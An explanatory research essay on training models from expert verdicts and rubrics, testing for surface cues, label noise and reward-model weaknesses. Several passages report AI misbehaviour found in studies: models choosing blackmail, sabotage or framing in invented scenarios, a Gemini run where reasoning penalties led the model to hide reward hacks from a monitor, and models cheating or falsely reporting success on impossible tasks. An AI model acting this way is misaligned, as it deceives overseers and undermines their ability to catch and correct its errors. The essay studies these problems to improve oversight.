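The way scores are combined may matter less than these arguments suggest. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed, changed only the weights and the hierarchy, and found no consistent improvement, concluding that the design of the criteria matters more. But that test measured how well rubrics evaluate responses. Compensation should do more harm when a model is training to raise its score.

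### Rubrics that change during training

Even a good rubric becomes less useful once a model has learned to satisfy it. *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps rewriting its rubrics. It starts with a few questions that have expert answers. A language model proposes criteria, and the method scores each one by how much better the expert's answer meets it than the answering model's current answers do. A memory stores the successful criteria for use on new questions. The method then trains the answering model on the resulting rubrics and repeats the search with its improved answers, which are harder to tell from the expert's.

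In one medical example, a patient had been having stroke symptoms for five hours. The early criteria that earned the most credit included avoiding special formatting and answering in a single paragraph. These criteria distinguished the expert's answers from the model's but had nothing to do with medicine. After the update, the search found a better criterion, which was to compare the recommended treatment with the alternatives and explain why it suits the patient.

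Xu and colleagues measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Source of the rubrics | Medical questions | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 49.6% | – |
| Written from a few examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| *SibylSense*, without harder answers | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| *SibylSense*, with harder answers | 60.6% | 52.9% |

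The harder answers clearly helped on the medical questions but made almost no difference to the summaries. For the lie-detector agent, the equivalent would be to collect new verdicts once all its proposals include controls. Having a control would no longer separate good proposals from bad ones, so the next criterion would have to be about what the control does. But the researcher would have to keep judging proposals, because verdicts on earlier proposals can't reveal a fault the agent has only just learned to produce.

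### Explaining the principle

A rubric specifies what earns points but usually not why. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles in its constitution for Claude with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which explains how the company wants the model to behave and why. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand those reasons in order to apply broad principles in situations that specific rules don't cover. It generally favours judgement over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it keeps. In most cases, it wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct such rules itself.

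In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reasons helps. In invented scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of trials on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the harmful option reduced the rate only to 15%.

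They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction telling the assistant to think carefully about its role, be open and respect rules. They removed this instruction before training. The assistant still avoided the harmful option every time, but its responses explained the ethical considerations more often. Training on the best version of these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts.

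Both sets of transcripts show the same decision, so the difference must come from the rest of the response. The reasons may not be the only cause, because the extra instruction also encouraged openness and deference to people, and the model may have learned a more cautious character from the transcripts. The explanations were also written by Claude rather than elicited from an expert.

Another experiment suggests that explanations help a model generalise. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as training on the best transcripts of the scenarios themselves, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did best on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow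 the constitution more closely, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%.

They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of this text was about the test scenarios. The comparison model wasn't trained on any such documents, so the result doesn't show whether explanations work better than a plain list of principles. The trained model also still answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks than when asked what *you* think, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the views it had learned to describe.

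### What the reason adds to the verdict

In most of these experiments, the expert never gives a reason. In OpenRubrics and CDRRM, the expert only labels which of two responses is better, and a model writes the criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* concludes that model judges have already learned a good deal about human preferences and mainly lack an explicit way to apply it. That may well be true for images and everyday answers, but it is less convincing for research proposals, since the best model on TASTE reached only 60% even with the researchers' own rubric.

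An expert's reason can add information that the verdict lacks. In the example with three criteria, one sentence from the researcher would identify the right criterion and could also state an exception.

An expert's stated reason can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Some participants in Wu's experiment defended a response they had rejected, and training on their explanations would have taught a model the opposite of their judgement. Written reasoning doesn't always help a model either, as the results on journal tiers showed.

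A fair test would train three copies of one model on the same verdicts from the senior researcher. The first would get only the verdicts, the second would also get the researcher's reasons, and the third would instead get the verdicts with plausible reasons written by a language model that had not seen the researcher's. If the second and third did equally well on new proposals, any gain over the first would come from having a sensible explanation, whatever its source, and interviewing the researcher would not have been worth the time. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

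## Testing what the model has learned

A model trained on the senior researcher's verdicts can agree with 95% of the researcher's past decisions even if it has learned only a surface cue.

### A surface cue that scores 95%

In an invented set of 100 past proposals, the researcher rejected every study in which the instruction gave away the label and accepted the rest. Nearly all the rejected studies used a probe, while almost none of the accepted ones did.

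| What the proposal contains | Number | Researcher's verdict | Model that learned the flaw | Model that learned "probe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw and a probe | 40 | Reject | Right | Right |
| Neither | 55 | Accept | Right | Right |
| The flaw only | 3 | Reject | Right | Wrong |
| A probe only | 2 | Accept | Right | Wrong |

The model that learned the cue scores 95%, while the one that learned the flaw scores 100% only because this researcher's verdicts are perfectly consistent. If the researcher gave the opposite verdict one time in ten, the models would score about 86% and 90%. A developer who had only one model, with a score of 88%, couldn't tell which of the two it was.

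The developer should therefore write contrast cases that contain exactly one of the two features, such as ten flawed studies without a probe and ten sound studies with one. The model that learned the cue would get all 20 wrong. Even with the wavering researcher, it would match only about two of the 20 verdicts, while the other model would match about 18. Only five of the 100 past proposals were of this kind, so collecting 20 from new proposals would take about 400.

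Both kinds of contrast case are necessary, because a model that rejects everything would get the ten flawed studies right. The developer should also report the score on the 20 contrast cases separately, because the cue model could get all of them wrong and still score 79% when they are averaged with the 100 old proposals.

A model that gets all 20 test cases right could still be wrong on up to 14% of cases of the same kind, at 95% confidence.

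### Answers that survive a change of order

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks that don't require anyone to guess the cue. Its benchmark, Taste-Bench, is unrelated to TASTE and takes its answers from results instead of expert opinion. Its 502 questions come from records of AI agents working on programming and machine-learning research. Each question shows a record up to a point where two directions were available, and the tested model picks one without seeing what happened next.

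Some questions come from two attempts at the same task that took different approaches, one with a better result than the other. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent tried one approach, failed, and then succeeded with another.

One check is whether a model can pick the right answer from the wording alone. Pan and colleagues showed four language models the two options without the task or the record, and dropped any question that all four answered correctly. On the programming questions built from pairs of attempts, the models were right 76% to 86% of the time before this filter and 35% to 64% of the time after it. The four models were fairly old, so a newer one might still find clues they missed. A developer could run the same check by giving the trained model only the titles of the researcher's proposals. If it still predicts the verdicts well, it doesn't need to understand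 the designs to do so.

The other check, which Tong and colleagues used on pairs of papers, gives credit only if the model chooses correctly with the options in both orders. Random guessing then scores 25%, and always picking the first option scores 0%.

| Model | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 292 | 54 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 254 | 51 | 197 |
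| GLM-5.2 | 254 | 101 | 147 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 200 | 137 | 165 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models, at 59.7% with programming and research weighted equally. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 tied on answers that stayed correct when the order was reversed. With only one order, GLM-5.2 would have scored about 25 more correct answers than Claude Opus 5, because its answer changed with the order about twice as often.

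Reversing the order exposes inconsistency but not reliance on a surface cue, because a model that rejects every study with a probe does so in either order. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were also consistent across both orders, so they look more like mistaken judgements than guesses.

The models averaged 62.3% accuracy on questions where the record already contained a decisive fact, but only 21.0% where further work was needed to settle the matter. Longer reasoning didn't help. A developer should sort test proposals by how visible their flaws are, because a model could get a high overall score by catching only the obvious flaws.

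### New topics, other experts and lost proposals

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn this kind of judgement. They split the 390 programming questions into two halves that shared no tasks, trained one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model on each half, and tested each copy on the other half.

On the questions used for training, accuracy in a single order rose from 48.6% to 92.9%. On unseen tasks, accuracy averaged over both orders rose from 42.7% to 62.4%, less than half the improvement seen on the training questions. When an answer counted only if it was correct in both orders, accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. By that standard, the trained models gained 104 correct answers but lost 34 that the original model had got right.

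Even this test could have been harder. Both halves drew on the same 11 software projects, so a model could have learned some patterns specific to those projects along with more general judgement. A test of the senior researcher's model on a new topic should use something like the flattery study, which has the flaw but doesn't mention lies or probes.

The improvement did have a practical use. When a coding agent received the trained models' choices as advice, its success rate on 41 held-out tasks rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Always-correct advice raised it to 39.0%. However, the advice covered decisions that had come up in earlier attempts at the same tasks. A developer who hands an agent a new problem doesn't know in advance where the difficult decisions will be.

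Verdicts from experts who took no part in the training can show whether the model has learned one person's habits. The developer should compare how often the model and the original expert each agree with them. A perfect copy of the researchers who supplied the TASTE labels would agree with their colleagues only about 77% of the time. A model that agrees with its own expert on 90% of proposals and with the other experts on 55% has probably learned that expert's habits, which is fine only if the developer wanted it to.

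The developer should count good proposals that the model rejects separately from bad ones that it accepts. A model that rejects everything can agree with most of a strict researcher's verdicts, even though it rejects every good proposal. A model that applies its instructions too broadly also rejects good proposals. In everyday use nobody notices these mistakes, because the rejected proposals never reach the researcher.

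Reading a random sample of the model's rejections shows roughly how many good proposals it has rejected. Suppose the model rejects 150 proposals, the researcher reads 20 of them, and two are good. The best estimate is that 15 of the 150 are good, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 48, and narrowing it requires reading many more.

### Wrong labels that accuracy hides

Wu, whose participants often defended choices they hadn't made, also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took about 160,000 preference pairs, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of them, and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

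| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu also tracked the *reward margin*, which is how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one on average. The margin halved at 16.3% wrong labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

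The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the margin can shrink so much while accuracy barely moves. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, so a lead of about 2.2 points fits their choices best. If someone swaps a fifth of the labels, A wins only 74% of the recorded choices, and the best-fitting lead falls to about 1.0. A still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

If every lead shrank in proportion, the damage would be harmless, because the ranking would survive. The right-hand column of the table shows that this didn't happen. With 10% of labels swapped, the model changed its mind about 11% of the test pairs, but almost as many changes happened to be improvements as mistakes, so they nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. (Two models trained on identical labels would also disagree about some pairs, so the swaps didn't cause all of these changes.)

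Wrong labels did the most harm on close calls. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, either on the clearest pairs or on the closest ones. Swapping the clearest pairs changed the smaller model's preferences on 23% of test pairs, while swapping the closest changed them on 40%. This is worrying because experts are also most likely to waver on close calls. But Wu reversed *every* close pair, whereas an expert who was guessing would get about half of them right, so the harm in practice should be smaller.

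The damaged models also relied more on response length, a surface cue. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Scores still tended to rise with length when half the labels were swapped, which leaves nothing to learn about preferences.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks scored higher when a smaller share of the training labels was wrong, and were no better than random when half were swapped. Yet the model trained on half-swapped labels gave its own picks higher and higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

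Both reward models were small, and larger ones may tolerate more errors. Wu could detect even a 10% rate of wrong labels by training several models and comparing them with models trained on clean labels, but developers rarely have clean labels. A few hundred pairs that an expert has judged twice, with the inconsistent ones removed, would be a partial substitute.

### Preferences that the training data never mentioned

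Preference training can also change judgements on subjects that the data doesn't cover. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 product categories. For running shoes, the most common answer was Nike when the models were asked to name a brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend some and then pick one. The most common answer differed between the two prompts in 26 of the 42 categories.

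To find out where the change came from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The main shift occurred during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At that stage, the probability of picking the recommended brand over the better-known one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points.

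The preference pairs contained almost nothing about these brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of them for requests for advice in the 26 categories, and the chosen answer named the recommended brand only three times. The shift also went beyond brands. When one model had to choose a sauce, its probability of choosing pesto rose from 5% before any fine-tuning to 27% after training on sample answers and 67% after DPO.

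Parikh suspects that the preferences came from the language models that judged which answers were better. One of the three models had learned from GPT-4o's ratings, and DPO moved its picks towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). This is suggestive, but Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that gave the ratings. The three models also came from one laboratory and shared much of their training recipe. In one of them, the brands it wrote changed at a later stage than the probabilities did.

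Training a model on a researcher's verdicts about lie detectors might also change how it judges interpretability work or user surveys. Reading the training data wouldn't reveal this. To check, the developer can give the model the same choices on unrelated topics before and after training, then ask the researcher whether they welcome any large shifts.

### When training reaches the written reasoning

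Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to show what it has learned, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. A model might write "the instruction predicts the label" before it rejects a study even if it has not learned to reject studies for that reason.

Google saw this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacks*, ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

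Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. A monitor that counted only mentions would therefore have reported a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

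The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

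The same could happen to the researcher's reasons. If a developer rewards the model for writing that the instruction reveals the label, the model may learn to write this regardless of how it reached its verdict. Contrast cases test the verdict, so they remain useful even if the written reasons become unreliable.

### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that training an agent on a researcher's decisions to approve or reject its proposals makes the remaining errors harder to find. The paper concerns agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

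Training an agent on reviewers' approval penalises only the errors that reviewers notice. As training removes those errors, the agent's remaining mistakes are increasingly the ones that people are least likely to catch. Reviewers then see fewer faults and may conclude that the system is safe when it isn't.

Suppose the researcher catches 90% of obvious flaws and 10% of hidden ones. The argument then depends on whether training makes the agent fix its obvious flaws or turn half of them into hidden ones.

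| Per 100 proposals | Before training | If training fixes obvious flaws | If training hides half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaw | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden flaw | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Sound | 70 | 88 | 79 |
| Rejected by the researcher | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Flawed share of approved proposals | 14% | 9% | 18% |

In both cases the rejection rate falls sharply and nearly all the remaining flaws are hidden, as Bowkis and colleagues predict. But the approved work has improved in one case and become worse in the other, and the researcher can't tell which from the rejections alone. Google's accidental experiment shows that training can hide faults, though the penalty in that experiment acted on the model's reasoning, not on a human reviewer's verdicts.

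The argument also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are systematic. An agent can learn to exploit a reviewer who never checks who told the model to lie, but not one who misses flaws at random. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Researchers who judged proposals for TASTE agreed with each other about half the time, which suggests a lot of random variation, but a blind spot they all shared wouldn't have shown up as disagreement. People's preference for longer answers is clearer evidence of a predictable weakness.

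Another premise is that nobody can safely correct the errors by trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment research with physics, where experiments eventually exposed mistaken theories such as the luminiferous aether. A developer can't release a dangerous AI system to find out whether a safety assessment was wrong. The premise is convincing for the final decision to release a system, but it doesn't hold for all the work before that. Von Klinski and colleagues could test the objection about instructions with an ordinary experiment, and a wrong verdict would have harmed nobody.

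Many studies may also share the same error. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten are wrong about once in ten million cases. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they are all wrong in one case out of five. Copies of one model share their training, so approval from ten copies may be little stronger evidence than approval from one.

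Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests as evidence that current models produce convincing but false work. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they predict that the errors will become harder to catch than human ones. Human researchers also write for the approval of reviewers, so the difference between them and models is one of degree.

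One of the tests they propose would help a developer now. One team uses an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them. On a smaller scale, someone could take proposals the researcher has accepted, insert a known flaw into half of them, and slip them into the weekly pile. The share of these flaws the researcher catches would estimate the figures the invented example had to assume. The estimate may be too optimistic, since flaws a person thinks of inserting are probably easier to notice than those that survive training.

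### What better checks cost

Fresh expert verdicts are the most direct remedy, because neither the model nor its developer has seen them. The TASTE researchers had six minutes per proposal, and at that rate 40 verdicts take four hours of a senior researcher's time. The developer also has to keep collecting new verdicts, because experts' criteria change over time and agents learn to produce new kinds of proposal.

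LLM judges are a cheaper source of labels, but Wu found them easy to sway. After a model had chosen between two responses, Wu told it that the other one was much better and that it should reconsider. Among the 13 models for which this test ran correctly, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. These were older models, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But a judge that gives way this easily is a poor check on an agent that can argue for its proposals.

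The developer can save expert time by asking only about proposals where the model's prediction is uncertain. The verdicts on these proposals usually improve the model most, but experts are also most likely to get them wrong, and Wu's results show how much errors on borderline proposals can matter. Checking these verdicts by asking twice, or by asking two experts, doubles the expert time they take.

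The model that learned "probe" as a reason for rejection is confident about every study that uses one, including the sound ones, so this method would never show the expert the cases that would correct it. The expert should therefore spend some time on randomly chosen proposals and contrast cases, however confident the model is about them.

An expert who reviews the proposals the model accepts can catch the bad ones, but also has to read a sample of the rejections to find good proposals the model turned down. If the model accepts ten of 40 proposals, the expert can read those ten and five of the rejected ones in an hour and a half, instead of spending four hours on all 40. This saves no time if the expert has to read everything to be safe, and an expert who sees mostly good work may start to skim.

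The final reviewer's verdicts are attractive training data because they are recent and come from the right person, but an agent trained on them starts adapting to that reviewer's blind spots. The developer should permanently keep at least some verdicts out of training, ideally those of a second expert whose judgement the agent has never learned from.
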